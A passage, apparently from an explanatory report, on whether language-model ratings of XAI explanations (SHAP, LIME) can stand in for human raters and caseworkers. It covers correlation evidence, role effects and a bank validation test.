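| People's rating | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Model's rating | 5 | 6 | 2 | 3 |

The rank correlation across these four pairs is 0.6, although people score explanation A higher on both qualities and the model scores B higher on both. An operator who used the model's scores to choose between A and B would pick the explanation that people scored lower.

The correlations for individual qualities in *XAI-Arena* ranged from 1.0 for simplicity to −0.89 for actionability, the quality closest to usefulness. Each is based on only four explanations, so Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues treat them as exploratory. The overall correlation of 0.69 is no evidence that the model judges actionability correctly, although four explanations are too few to prove that it ranks them in reverse.

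The role GPT-5.4 was assigned had a large effect on its ratings for simplicity and clarity but little effect on those for faithfulness. This is consistent with the view that simplicity and clarity depend on the reader and faithfulness does not. However, the result shows only how GPT-5.4 simulates the four roles, because the validation averaged across them and did not compare each role with real managers or developers.

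GPT-5.4's faithfulness ratings had a correlation of only −0.13 with a test that removes the most important features and measures the change in output, so the small effect on faithfulness does not show that the model measured it. The ratings correlated much more strongly (0.66 to 0.75) with measures of an explanation's stability. This may be partly because SHAP was generally more stable than a rival method, LIME, and also got higher faithfulness ratings. The prompts named the explanation method, so the model may have been rating the method's reputation. Jacovi and Goldberg's warning about human judges applies equally to a model that sees only the explanation and a description of the system.

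Even perfect agreement with people's ratings would not show that a model can predict how well people perform. Ratings record what readers think of an explanation, and satisfaction ratings have already proved a poor guide to what readers can do with it. If a is the correlation between the model's ratings and people's, and b is the correlation between people's ratings and their performance, the correlation between the model's ratings and people's performance can lie anywhere in the range

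ab ± √[(1 − a²)(1 − b²)]

With a = 0.69 and b = 0.30, this range is −0.48 to 0.90. So a model's scores could agree fairly well with people's ratings and still be higher for the explanations that people do worst with.

Showing that models' results agree with people's performance requires performance data from both. Kenny and colleagues had such data in their experiments on teaching, reliance and model improvement, but for engagement and recourse they used only ratings of what the model would do. In performance tests, as in simulatability tests, a strong model may not need the explanation. Kenny and colleagues left a second reliance task, identifying a person's profession from a biography, out of their main results, partly because the models did so well unaided. As models improve, they may become worse stand-ins for caseworkers on such tasks.

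A bank that wants to use a model as a stand-in for its caseworkers can first test it on results the bank already has. Suppose the caseworkers have checked drafts with planted errors using three different displays. The engineers can give the model the same drafts and displays and see whether ranking the displays by errors caught produces the same order. A useless stand-in would match that order by chance one time in six, so one test is weak evidence. It would pass two such tests on unrelated tasks one time in 36.
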